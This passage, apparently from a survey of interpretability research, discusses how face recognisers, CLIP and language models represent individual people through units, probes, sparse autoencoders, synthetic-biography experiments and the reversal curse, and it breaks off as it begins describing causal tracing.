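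### What a single unit in a face recogniser contains

Parde and colleagues tested how much a single unit in their face recogniser contributes to telling people apart. They used 22,248 face images of 3,531 people and compared about 31 million pairs. They measured accuracy as the probability that the network would score two pictures of the same person as more similar than two pictures of different people. Accuracy was almost 100% with all 512 units and fell noticeably only when they cut the number to 16. It was still 80% with four randomly chosen units and 72% with two, compared with 50% for guessing.

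However, 80% on this measure is far too low to identify someone, so four units can narrow down the candidates but can't represent an individual. If you compared a photograph with another of the same person and with one of each of 3,530 other people, about 700 of the others would on average score higher than the right match.

The team also measured how much of the variation in a unit's activation depended on who was in the picture, how much on gender, and how much on viewpoint.

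| Property | Average share of a single unit's variation | Prediction from all 512 units |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | almost perfect |
| Gender | 0.45% | 91.1% correct |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | within about 7 degrees |

The 69% figure for identity is inflated because there were only about six pictures per person. Even randomly assigned names would have accounted for about 16% of the variation. But 69% is still very high, and no unit was below 65%. The units also contributed different information, since their activations were almost uncorrelated.

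Each of these units separates many people without representing any one of them. Parde and colleagues call these "identity-separator units", as opposed to units tuned to an identity. Height is similarly useful for telling people apart, because it differs much more between adults than between repeated measurements of the same adult, but no height belongs to just one person.

When Parde and colleagues rotated the axes to follow the directions in which the descriptions of faces varied most, identity, gender and viewpoint became easier to separate. Identity was mainly in the first 150 directions, gender in roughly the next 50 and viewpoint in the rest. None of the original units lined up with any one property. Parde and colleagues argue that there was no reason to expect them to, because training rewards separating people, and any set of perpendicular axes can do that equally well. The angle between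 two descriptions stays the same if all descriptions rotate together. The CLIP layer, by contrast, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, as an MLP layer does, which may partly explain why Goh and colleagues found its neurons easier to interpret than random directions.

The result also suggests that recordings from a small number of neurons can mislead. A neurophysiologist who recorded from a few of these 512 units would find that they responded more strongly to some people than to others, and might well report neurons tuned to identity. The same researcher would probably conclude that the network had filtered out viewpoint, although all the units together contain plenty of information about it. Predictions of viewpoint from 32 units were no better than chance. A typical session in the human recordings captured about 42 units, so failing to decode which picture of a person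 a patient saw is weak evidence that the region doesn't represent the difference.

### Single-identity units and lookalikes

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, reported units that appear to respond to one person. They showed 500 photographs of 50 celebrities to VGG-16, an older network trained on faces. A unit counted as selective for a celebrity if its responses differed significantly between people and its response to that celebrity was at least two standard deviations above its average across all 50. They found "single-identity" units, which met this test for one celebrity, and "multiple-identity" units, which met it for several and became more common in later layers.

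This threshold is lenient. If a unit's responses to the 50 celebrities followed a bell curve, about one celebrity would exceed it on average. One of Parde's separator units could therefore easily count as a single-identity unit, even though it responded to everyone to varying degrees.

Two other results make it unlikely that these units are dedicated to individuals. VGG-16 had been trained on only 23 of the 50 celebrities, and the findings were similar when the team left those 23 out. The network can't have learned a unit for somebody who wasn't in its training data, so the faces of the other 27 must have happened to match patterns that units already detected. The selective units could also distinguish between 50 other celebrities, which would be very hard if each unit responded only to one of the original 50.

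Many multiple-identity units responded to people who look alike. Wang and colleagues arranged the 500 photographs on a two-dimensional map, placing faces close together if the network represented them similarly. In the two layers they examined most closely, 24.9% and 36.5% of the multiple-identity units responded to people who were neighbours on the map. Such a unit typically covered 5 to 6% of the map. The team had already reported this region-based coding in human neurons, and the later study *A neural computational framework for face processing* describes neurons in the medial temporal lobe that respond to a region of a face space built from activity in the visual cortex. Most multiple-identity units in the artificial network did not show this pattern, however, so similar appearance explains only some of the shared responses.

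The team also switched units off. Removing all the single-identity units reduced accuracy about as much as removing a random 10% of all units, and removing all the multiple-identity units reduced it even less. Removing both kinds had about the same effect as removing a random 30%. The network therefore has considerable redundancy. The team removed the units for all 50 celebrities at once. A test closer to Lettvin's imaginary surgery would remove only the units that prefer Hugh Jackman, one of the celebrities VGG-16 was trained on, and check whether the network could still recognise the other 49.

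### Comparing networks with brains

Researchers can't match a particular artificial unit with a particular brain cell, so they usually compare how the two systems respond to the same pictures. Within each system, they calculate how much the responses to every pair of pictures or people differ, then correlate the two lists of differences. A positive correlation means that people who produce similar responses in the brain also tend to produce similar activations in the network.

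Wang and colleagues did this with the same celebrities and 667 neurons in the human amygdala and hippocampus, of which 76 responded differently to different people. The correlation was strongest at the network's final layer for the human neurons, and at earlier layers for a monkey's visual cortex. This order fits the usual account, in which visual areas process a face before the medial temporal lobe does. For their main human result, the team used only the ten celebrities to whom the neurons responded most often, which gives 45 pairs, but they found a similar pattern with all 50 celebrities. Because the test contained only faces, it couldn't show whether the human neurons responded to appearance or to the person.

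If the hippocampus represents meaning, networks trained on captions should explain its activity better than purely visual ones. Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues tested this in *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022), using brain scans of five people who had each seen 50 pictures 35 times. They compared four multimodal networks, including CLIP, with eight purely visual networks and three language models. For each picture, the language models received the text "a photo of" followed by the name of the object.

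The functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scans measure activity in small blocks of tissue called voxels. The five participants' activity patterns had no measurable similarity across the whole hippocampus, so the team kept only the 30 voxels with the strongest responses, the number at which agreement between participants peaked. In those voxels, the multimodal networks as a group matched brain activity significantly better than either of the other groups did. The multimodal networks explained all the variation that could be explained, given how much the participants differed.

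CLIP was not significantly better than ResNet, a standard visual network. Combining networks into groups made the difference significant, but did not add participants. Multimodal networks also had a significant advantage in the fusiform region, a visual area, so the effect is not specific to the part of the brain with concept cells. The pictures showed objects and animals, not familiar people.

A voxel also contains a very large number of neurons, and neighbouring concept cells tend to respond to unrelated things, so their average would reveal little about any one cell. The study is modest evidence that training on both pictures and language makes a network's overall arrangement of things more like that of the hippocampus, but it provides very little evidence about whether CLIP's Trump neuron works like a human concept cell.

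### Looking for people in combinations of units

Combinations of neurons represent most of the people CLIP recognises, so it makes sense to look for directions in its activations as well as for single neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to find these directions. It rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few features, each with its own direction, from a dictionary that may contain many thousands. If the method worked perfectly, Aniston could have her own feature even though she has no neuron.

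Work on vision networks has mostly looked for broader features. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) found that the pictures that most activated CLIP's original units had little in common, while autoencoder features captured attributes such as blond hair in photographs of celebrities. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) identified features that respond to groups of related categories. A feature for blond hair responds to many people besides Aniston.

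Standard ways of scoring features may also overlook good candidates. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) scores a neuron or feature by how similar the pictures that activate it are, giving more weight to those that activate it strongly. A separate image network measures the similarity. If that network mainly compares appearance, a feature that responds to both Aniston's face and her written name will score lower than one that responds to close-ups of blond women. A more direct test would check whether a feature responds to Aniston in photographs, drawings and writing, but not to Lisa Kudrow or to strangers who look like Aniston.

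*SCOUT* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to find features in face recognisers that correspond to attributes chosen by the user. It changes one feature at a time and measures how much the attribute changes and how well the person's identity is preserved. The aim is to edit someone's appearance while keeping them recognisable as the same person, which is almost the opposite of finding a feature for one person.

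Newer vision-language models, which can answer questions about pictures, pass the output of a vision network to a language model. A person's identity might therefore become available in the vision network or only later. *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (2024) compares models' answers to the same questions about a person, such as Robin Williams, when given his name and when given his picture. It then copies activations from one run into another to find the layer at which the model has identified the person in the picture. The study found a gap between the models' use of visual and written information, so a model that can recall a fact from a person's name may not recall it as readily from their face.

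Some of these models can name very few people. In *VLMs Need Words* (2026), InternVL3.5-14B correctly named Barack Obama in all four photographs and Cristiano Ronaldo in one of four, but none of the other celebrities tested. It mistook Ronaldo for the actor Paul Walker in one picture and gave no name in the other two. The model may still represent the other celebrities internally. In the same study's tests with unfamiliar shapes, a classifier using the model's activations matched the shapes considerably more accurately than the model did in its written answers.

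## Reading a person's identity from a language model's activations

Few people have their own neuron in CLIP, and language models contain information about far more people than CLIP does. To test whether a language model has identified someone, researchers therefore usually examine a whole vector of activations, most often the residual stream at the last token of the name. They look for a rule that turns this vector into an identity. The rule can be as simple as "closest to the average vector for mentions of Obama", or it can be a trained classifier or a second network. If the rule works on new sentences, the vector contained the person's identity, but this shows only where the identity is represented (representational localization), not whether the model uses it.

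### Shared names and multiple names

"Obama" can mean Barack or Michelle, and a text can call Barack Obama "President Obama" or just "Obama". A model that recorded only spelling would mix up Barack and Michelle, and might treat Barack's different names as different people. In *On Entity Identification in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) tested five models for both mistakes, using about 160,000 English sentences that mentioned 7,877 people, places, organisations and other entities. These models process a name using only the text up to that point, so the team gave them each sentence twice in a row and took the name's vector from the second copy.

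They averaged the vectors for each entity's mentions, then assigned every mention to the nearest average. Suppose nine of ten mentions of Barack Obama are closest to his average, but so are three mentions of Michelle Obama. His cluster then has a purity of 75% (9 of its 12 mentions are his) and an "inverse purity" of 90% (it contains 9 of his 10 mentions). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.82.

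This score is nearly meaningless in a space with thousands of dimensions. Random vectors scored 0.99 in 4,096 dimensions, higher than any of the language models. This happens because the random vectors hardly overlap and each one contributes to the average it is compared with. The team reduced the models' vectors to 20 dimensions with linear discriminant analysis, which picks the directions that best separate the labelled entities. Random vectors in 20 dimensions scored 0.01, while Llama 2 7B scored about 0.9. FastText, an older method that gives each word the same vector in every sentence, scored 0.85, as did GPT-2. Most mentions are evidently easy to identify from the words alone, so the harder cases are more informative.

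The table shows each model's F1 score at its best layer, averaged over levels of difficulty.

| Model | Same name, different entities | Same entity, different names |
|---|---|---|
| FastText | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| GPT-2 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 7B | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.89 | 0.83 |

The language models' scores range from 0.66 to about 0.9. Their use of context is clearest when entities share a name. At the input of Llama 2 7B, the vectors for Georgia the country and Georgia the US state are mixed together, but by layer 8 of 32 they are clearly separate. Random vectors scored 0.67 on this test by chance, so comparing the models with FastText, which scored 0.35, makes them look better than they are. When one entity has several names, GPT-2 is barely better than FastText, and even the larger models do poorly if the names look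 very different. Llama 2 7B scored only 0.5 for the basketball team Saski Baskonia, also known as Taugrés. A singer with a legal name and a stage name could pose the same problem.

Sakata and colleagues also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that gives each entity a score, w · x + b, and picks the entity with the highest score. The probe learns a separate vector w and number b for each entity from labelled examples. Its F1 score was about 0.9, and it worked best about a fifth of the way through the models. So 20 numbers from an early layer are enough to tell thousands of entities apart. However, the team used the labels to choose the 20 directions, so the result doesn't show that the model treats this subspace as a unit. The method also can't detect that a model confuses Barack with Michelle Obama if the data mention only one of them.

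Better separation seems to help the model only slightly. Sakata and colleagues inserted an entity's vector into a question that asked Llama 2 13B to choose between that entity and its nearest neighbour, such as San Diego and San Francisco. The model chose correctly about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but its accuracy correlated only weakly with the entity's F1 score (0.18).

### Regenerating a name from one vector

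Clustering and probes can only pick a person from a fixed list. *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models* avoids this restriction by making the model write out the name. The researchers fed the vector from the last token of a name back into the model as if it were an input token. They followed it with a trained vector that acts as an instruction to write the name, and left the model's weights unchanged.

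Phi-2 produced 64% of the names without context, compared with 9% of random three-token sequences, so the model doesn't simply keep a copy of the last few tokens. But it could already produce 33% of the names from the last token's input vector, before any layer had processed it. Some names are a single token, and others are presumably easy to guess from their endings. The layers therefore account for roughly half of the successes.

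The team sorted the names by token count and by how often they appeared in the Pile, a large public collection of text. Familiar names were easier to regenerate than rare ones, and familiarity mattered more than length, although longer names tend to be rarer. For familiar names, a vector from a middle layer is often enough to reproduce the whole name, almost as if it were one word in the vocabulary. For rare names, the last token usually doesn't contain the whole name, but the model can copy the earlier tokens.

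In some mistakes, the vector apparently specified the person's nationality and field but not the individual. For example, Phi-2 misidentified Roberto Mancini as Carlo Mazzone, another figure in Italian football, and the Norwegian biathlete Ole Einar Bjørndalen as a Norwegian skier. Other answers counted as mistakes were correct, such as "John Major" for "Major", so the published accuracy is a lower bound.

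A vector that is good for recovering a name isn't necessarily good for recovering facts. When the team averaged the vectors of all the tokens in a name, Phi-2 regenerated more names, but the averaged vectors were worse for predicting which country a landmark is in. A simple linear map could predict the country quite well from the last token's vector alone. Researchers can therefore read someone's name from a vector without having found the model's knowledge about them.

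### Features for famous people

Someone has to label the entities before they can train a probe. A sparse autoencoder doesn't need labels. Two equations turn an activation vector x into its reconstruction x̂:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(x · eᵢ + bᵢ)

x̂ = c + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

The first equation, the encoder, measures how active feature i is. Its vector eᵢ detects a pattern, bᵢ sets a threshold, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The second equation, the decoder, multiplies each feature's direction vᵢ by its activity and adds the results to a fixed vector c. The formulas look much like those for an MLP layer, but the autoencoder learns to reproduce its own input. Training minimises

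|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁|v₁| + f₂|v₂| + f₃|v₃| + …),

averaged over many tokens. The first term penalises errors in the reconstruction, and the second penalises active features. A larger λ therefore leads to fewer active features, usually at the cost of a worse reconstruction. Many newer autoencoders, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the most active features. If the method works well, the vector for a token in Margaret Thatcher's obituary might become the sum of a Thatcher direction, a direction for death, and some others.

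In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any given token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens, which left roughly 12 million working features.

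Templeton and colleagues found features for Thatcher, Abraham Lincoln, Amelia Earhart, Albert Einstein and Rosalind Franklin, among others. Like concept cells, these features responded to descriptions of the people and their historical context as well as to their names. Although each feature is labeled with one person's name, the evidence that it is specific to that person is limited. The team measured specificity for four other features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and found that strong activations almost always matched the label while weaker ones often didn't. They also found it hard to measure how reliably a feature responds when its subject comes up. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a critique on an online forum, objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is usually active on text unrelated to the bridge. An "Einstein" feature could also respond weakly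 to many other physicists, much as CLIP's Trump neuron responds to Mike Pence.

Most people are probably too obscure to have a feature. For cities, animals, foods and chemical elements, a dictionary with N working features had about an even chance of including a concept that appeared in the training text slightly less than once per N tokens. If the same rule holds for people, someone would need to appear about once every 12 million tokens to have an even chance of a feature in the largest dictionary. Someone mentioned once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary of about a billion features. However, a model can still contain information about a person who has no feature. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the team found features for only about 60% of them. The model may represent the others with a combination of broader features.

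### Different dictionaries, different features

A dictionary's features depend on its size. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Claude dictionary became two features in the next and eleven in the largest. A feature for Einstein might split in the same way, for example into one for his physics and another for the use of his name to mean a genius, and neither would respond to every mention of him.

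A feature for a person may also be a combination of broader features. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) trained a second autoencoder on the directions of an existing dictionary, which split an Einstein feature into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". That description also fits Max Planck, so it must leave out something that distinguishes Einstein. The study also found that larger dictionaries contain some information that smaller ones miss, so a small dictionary's list of features is incomplete.

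Two dictionaries of the same size can also differ if training starts from different random weights. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a dictionary of about 131,000 for Llama 3 8B were shared across different starting weights. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most features reappeared either nearly every time or almost never. The unstable features mattered much less to the model's predictions and tended to respond to word fragments and punctuation.

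The unstable features spanned much the same subspace in every run even though the individual directions changed, as in the earlier example of rotated axes. A second dictionary could therefore lack a person's feature while the information about them remained in the same subspace. But neither study tested features for people. By the frequency rule, a dictionary with 16,384 features has an even chance of including a concept only if the concept appears about once every 16,000 tokens, and few individuals are mentioned that often.

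In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue that this variation is compatible with a fixed set of true features. Under their theory, a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon would contain separate features for each player and for tennis. They prove that, under certain assumptions, larger dictionaries recover more of the true features, starting with the most common, which would help explain the frequency rule. They tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. In dictionaries of about 4,000 features, about 70% of the features had matches in every larger dictionary, up to 131,000 features. Some broad features disappeared as the dictionary grew and then returned at a larger size. This is good evidence that many common features aren't just accidents of dictionary size, but it doesn't settle whether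 Einstein is a basic feature or a compound, since the hierarchies they tested contained places, species and word beginnings rather than people.

Large dictionaries also make it easier to find a match by chance. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026), which used vision networks, even untrained autoencoders scored better at matching known concepts as their dictionaries grew from 128 to 4,096 features. Researchers who search millions of features for the one that best fits Einstein should therefore compare it with the best match in an untrained dictionary of the same size.

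### From reading to using

If researchers already know what they are looking for, a simple probe is usually better than a dictionary. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, review a test with 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers that used dictionary features did no better than classifiers that used the original activations, as expected, since the dictionary's reconstruction can't contain information that the original lacks. *Position* argues that dictionaries are more useful for discovering concepts that researchers hadn't thought to look for.

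Neither method alone shows what information the model uses. Templeton and colleagues gave Claude 3 Sonnet the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is" and set each active feature to zero in turn. The features that contributed most to the answer, "Sacramento", were for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. But only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect, and the California feature ranked 97th by activity. When the prompt asked for the team's biggest rival instead, the Bryant and Lakers features again mattered, but the California feature had little effect. The team called the example somewhat cherry-picked, and for some other prompts the method revealed no interesting intermediate steps.

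Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, point out that labelling a feature by the texts that activate it doesn't specify what the feature does. They used the model's weights to predict which output tokens each feature makes more likely. In two Gemma 2 models, about a quarter of the features clearly favoured a group of related tokens, by the thresholds they chose. They tested some of these features in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. Setting one to zero nearly always changed the score of its main token more than setting a comparable feature to zero did. The other features may do something else, such as changing which earlier tokens the next layer attends to. A feature that is active whenever a text mentions Thatcher could therefore make the word "Thatcher" more likely, help later layers find facts about her, or indicate only that the model recognises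 the name, as some features found by other researchers do.

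## Experiments that train models on invented people

Researchers rarely know what a large model's training text contained about Margaret Thatcher. If the model gives her birthplace correctly, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or the training text may have included the same question with its answer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, point out that filtering out such questions wouldn't rule out the second explanation, because a version in French or in bad grammar could remain. The model might also be guessing from the name, since one like Pietro Mennea suggests an Italian birthplace.

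Inventing people avoids these problems. Researchers choose each fact at random, so a name gives no hint of a birthplace. They also know how often each fact appears in the training data and in what words. If they draw everyone's university subject from 100 equally likely ones, guessing would be right about 1% of the time, so a model that does much better must have stored something about individuals. These controls also make invented people useful for testing methods of editing or removing facts.

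### Memorised biographies that can't answer questions

Allen-Zhu and Li invented 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birthplace, university, subject, employer and city of work. One of them, Anya Briar Forger, was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied communications at MIT and worked for Meta in Menlo Park. Each biography had six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence came from one of about 50 templates. The team trained small models from scratch on the biographies alone. They then fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on questions and answers about half the people and tested it on the other half.

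With one biography per person, a model with 124 million parameters went through the whole set 540 times and could reproduce the biographies almost perfectly. But it answered only 9.7% of the questions about the people left out of the fine-tuning. A model more than five times larger also failed, even after 1,350 passes. Giving the model several versions of each biography made a great difference:

| Biographies of each person | Correct answers |
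|---|---|
| One, sentences in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, standard order | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 96.6% |

Changing the order of the facts helped more than changing the wording. If the order never varies, the model can learn to predict each fact from the facts before it. There were 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birthplaces, so a date and a place together nearly always identify one person out of 100,000. The model can therefore predict "MIT" from Anya's birth date and "Princeton" without connecting MIT to her name. It then has no basis for answering a question that contains only her name. The birth date is the exception because it always came straight after the name, and the model got a third of the birth dates right.

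Probes supported this explanation. The team fed biographies into the trained models and used simple classifiers on the last layer to predict each attribute at several points in the text. In the model trained on single biographies, accuracy for the employer was about 2%, barely better than guessing, until the word just before the employer's name, where it jumped to almost 100%. After training on five reworded and shuffled biographies, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had stated any of them. A second probe, which received only the name, predicted attributes accurately in the same models that answered questions well.

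Allen-Zhu and Li's result suggests that transformers gather a person's attributes at their name, as Geva and colleagues saw in GPT-2 and GPT-J, only when the training text is varied. A failed probe at someone's name is also poor evidence that the model has no facts about them, because the model trained on single biographies could still recite Anya's employer if a prompt supplied the preceding sentences.

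Varying the biographies of some people also helps a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, and fine-tuned the model only on questions about these celebrities. Accuracy on questions about the original people, who still had one biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. When a language model wrote the biographies in a more natural style, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books instead of the celebrities didn't have this effect.

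### A plateau before the first facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) followed a 44-million-parameter model as it learned about 64,000 invented people. Each person came up about 32 times in a standard run, each time in a newly worded biography. The team tested the model on each person using sentence templates it had never seen used for that person, so it couldn't succeed by reciting memorized sentences.

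The model learned in three stages. It first learned which answers are possible, for example that a city follows "is a native of". Its error then stayed for a long time at the level of a guesser who knows the list of possible answers but nothing about any individual. For a university drawn from 200, this level is ln 200, or about 5.3. The model began to learn who had attended which university only after this plateau. The plateau's length was almost proportional to the number of people.

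During the plateau, the model was learning where to direct its attention. Zucchet and colleagues showed this by saving one model's attention patterns at different times and making a new model use them as it trained from scratch. With patterns from after the plateau, the new model had no plateau. Patterns from very early in training were worse than untrained ones, probably because the model at first attends to words such as "native of" instead of the name. Until attention reaches the name, a wrong prediction about someone's university does little to correct how the network processes that name.

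Uneven exposure shortens the plateau. In one experiment, the *i*-th most common person appeared with a probability proportional to 1/iˢ, where s = 0 means that everyone appears equally often. The plateau was shortest with s between 0.6 and 0.8, which made the most common person appear roughly 60 to 250 times as often as the thousandth. However, the model learned the rare people more slowly. It did better if it started with a small group and moved on to everyone later. With 128,000 people, this schedule reached 95% accuracy, whereas training on only 83,000 of them throughout would have given about 63% across the whole population. Training on the common people seems to develop the attention patterns that the model then uses for everyone, which may partly explain why including celebrities helped the model with other people in Allen-Zhu and Li's work.

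Once the model began to learn about individuals, it also began to give confident wrong answers about people it had never seen, though with less confidence than about people it had seen. When new people were added after training, accuracy on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, before the model had learned much about the new ones. Mixing in old biographies only partly prevented this. Further training on rare people from the original population didn't cause a similar collapse. The attention patterns hardly changed while the model was forgetting, and a tiny network with one hidden layer and no attention forgot in much the same way, so Zucchet and colleagues think the damage is mainly in the MLP layers. If so, changing those layers to teach the model about one person could easily damage what it has stored about others.

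### The reversal curse

A model that can retrieve a fact from a person's name may still be unable to retrieve the name from the fact. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on sentences about invented celebrities. Some sentences put the name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Others put the description first, such as one that identified the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* as Uriah Hawthorne. There were 30 facts of each kind, each with 30 paraphrases that kept the original order.

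| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

When the model was asked who directed *A Journey Through Time*, it gave "Daphne Barrington" no higher a probability than a random name from the set. Models can reverse a statement that is in the prompt, so this failure is not a general inability to reason backwards.

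Berglund and colleagues found a similar asymmetry for real people. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 child-parent pairs. When they gave it the parent from each pair and asked for the child, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. For example, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but couldn't name her son when given her name. Comparing 79% with 33% understates the difference, because the reverse test included only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about private individuals, which could have lowered its score on the reverse test. But the first Llama models, which had no such training, were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

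These models therefore don't seem to store each person in a single record that can be looked up from any direction. A database that links Cruise to his mother can be searched by either name. In a language model, learning to continue "Tom Cruise's mother is" may train an MLP neuron that detects Cruise to add a vector for Pfeiffer, but it doesn't train neurons that detect Pfeiffer to add one for Cruise. Anyone removing a fact about Pfeiffer would have to check both questions about her and questions whose answer is her name.

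*A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) notes that reversing a fact by swapping the two halves of a sentence doesn't always give a valid statement. If the training text says only that Hawthorne is a composer, a model that answers "Hawthorne" whenever someone asks for a composer has learned something that doesn't follow from the text.

### Causes and remedies

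Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, attribute the reversal curse to the training objective. A model trained only to predict the next token learns to predict later words from earlier ones. They found that neither larger models nor training on reversed tokens reliably solved the problem. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) also found that the objective matters. On one reversal test, GLM, which is trained to fill gaps in text, scored about 80%, while Llama scored 0%.

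Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, found that models learn to answer reverse questions only if training sometimes requires them to predict the name itself. They trained models to restore hidden words in sentences about the invented celebrities. BERT-Large then answered 86.4% of reverse questions correctly, and Gemma 3 4B answered 45.0%. When the training never hid the name that the reverse question asks for, both models scored zero.

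Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that models that answer reverse questions correctly probably still store a fact and its reverse as two separate entries. In the MLP layers, the activations for a fact and for its reverse were far apart, and a linear classifier couldn't reliably tell such pairs from certain pairs of different facts. However, they measured the distances for only 20 facts, and a nonlinear link between the entries is still possible.

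Other remedies change the training data. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and greatly improved their answers to reverse questions. They argue that the problem persists in models trained on trillions of tokens because most facts are rare. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the data in a different way and raised a one-billion-parameter model's accuracy from almost zero to about 50% on reversals such as inferring that Bob's wife is Alice from the fact that Alice's husband is Bob.

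Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that next-token prediction doesn't fully explain the reversal curse. When they gave each person a single vector instead of a name made of tokens, ordinary transformers learned to reverse facts, usually ranking the correct answer at or near the top. With two-token names, accuracy was zero. They suggest that the curse arises partly because a model represents a person differently in its lower layers, where it reads the name, than in its upper layers, where it is about to produce the name, and nothing links the two representations.

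The other reason is interference between similar names. Suppose an MLP layer produces the vectors for two people, *a* and *b*, from neuron activations h_a and h_b. If training calls for changes g_a and g_b to these vectors, one step of size η actually changes the first person's vector by

η|h_a|² g_a + η(h_a · h_b) g_b.

The second term is the part of *b*'s update that affects *a*. If both activation vectors have length 1 and their product is 0.3, that part is 30% of the update. Wang and Sun built a model that predicts vectors for people instead of the tokens of their names. It learned to reverse facts, but when each first or last name belonged to 20 people, the performance of the deeper versions could fall almost to zero. The design also requires knowing in advance where the network represents each person.

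### From small models to large ones

Berglund and colleagues found the reversal curse in GPT-3 and GPT-4, so it isn't limited to small models, but it is much weaker in newer ones. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, not all of them about people. For facts it had stored, GPT-5 answered 82.9% of direct questions and 74% of reverse questions. The gap shrank from 9 points to 2 when the model could reason before answering. The curse may be weaker in newer models simply because their training data contains more facts in both orders.

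In multiple-choice tests, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, which Calderon and colleagues take as evidence that the models have the association in both directions. But if "Tom Cruise" is among the options for Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, a model can start from Cruise and retrieve his mother, so it may need only the forward association. Reasoning could help in the same way by generating candidate answers for the model to check.

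Large models can also memorise facts without being able to answer questions about them reliably. Calderon and colleagues counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding Wikipedia passage. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably answer questions about 26–34% of them. For the least-visited fifth of pages, Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%. One would expect this if obscure people appear in fewer wordings, but the study didn't measure how many the models had seen.

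It is less certain that large models go through a plateau. Zucchet and colleagues tested models of up to 400 million parameters and only speculate that plateaus also occur with natural text. They compare their results with an experiment by Chang and colleagues (2024), who inserted new facts into the training text of a large language model. Each exposure slightly raised the probability of the right answer, but the gain faded if the fact didn't appear again. The problems with adding new facts later may carry over better to large models. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025), which also used invented biographies, confirmed its main findings on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

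Real biographies are far less uniform than invented ones. The biography of the invented Anya Briar Forger contains six facts, nearly all chosen independently, and mentions no spouse, parents or colleagues. A real person's facts are connected to each other and to other people, so a model can partly infer them. Researchers can therefore learn little from the synthetic biographies about how changing one person's facts would affect what a model can recall about the people around them.

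## Following a name to its facts by intervening on activations

Because a probe can find information that a model never uses, researchers also change some activations while the model runs and measure how its answer changes. The weights stay the same, so the change affects only that run.

### Corrupting a name and restoring one vector

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a widely used method called causal tracing. It runs the same prompt three times, for example "The spouse of Barack Obama is named":

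1. In the clean run, the researchers save the vector at every token position and layer.
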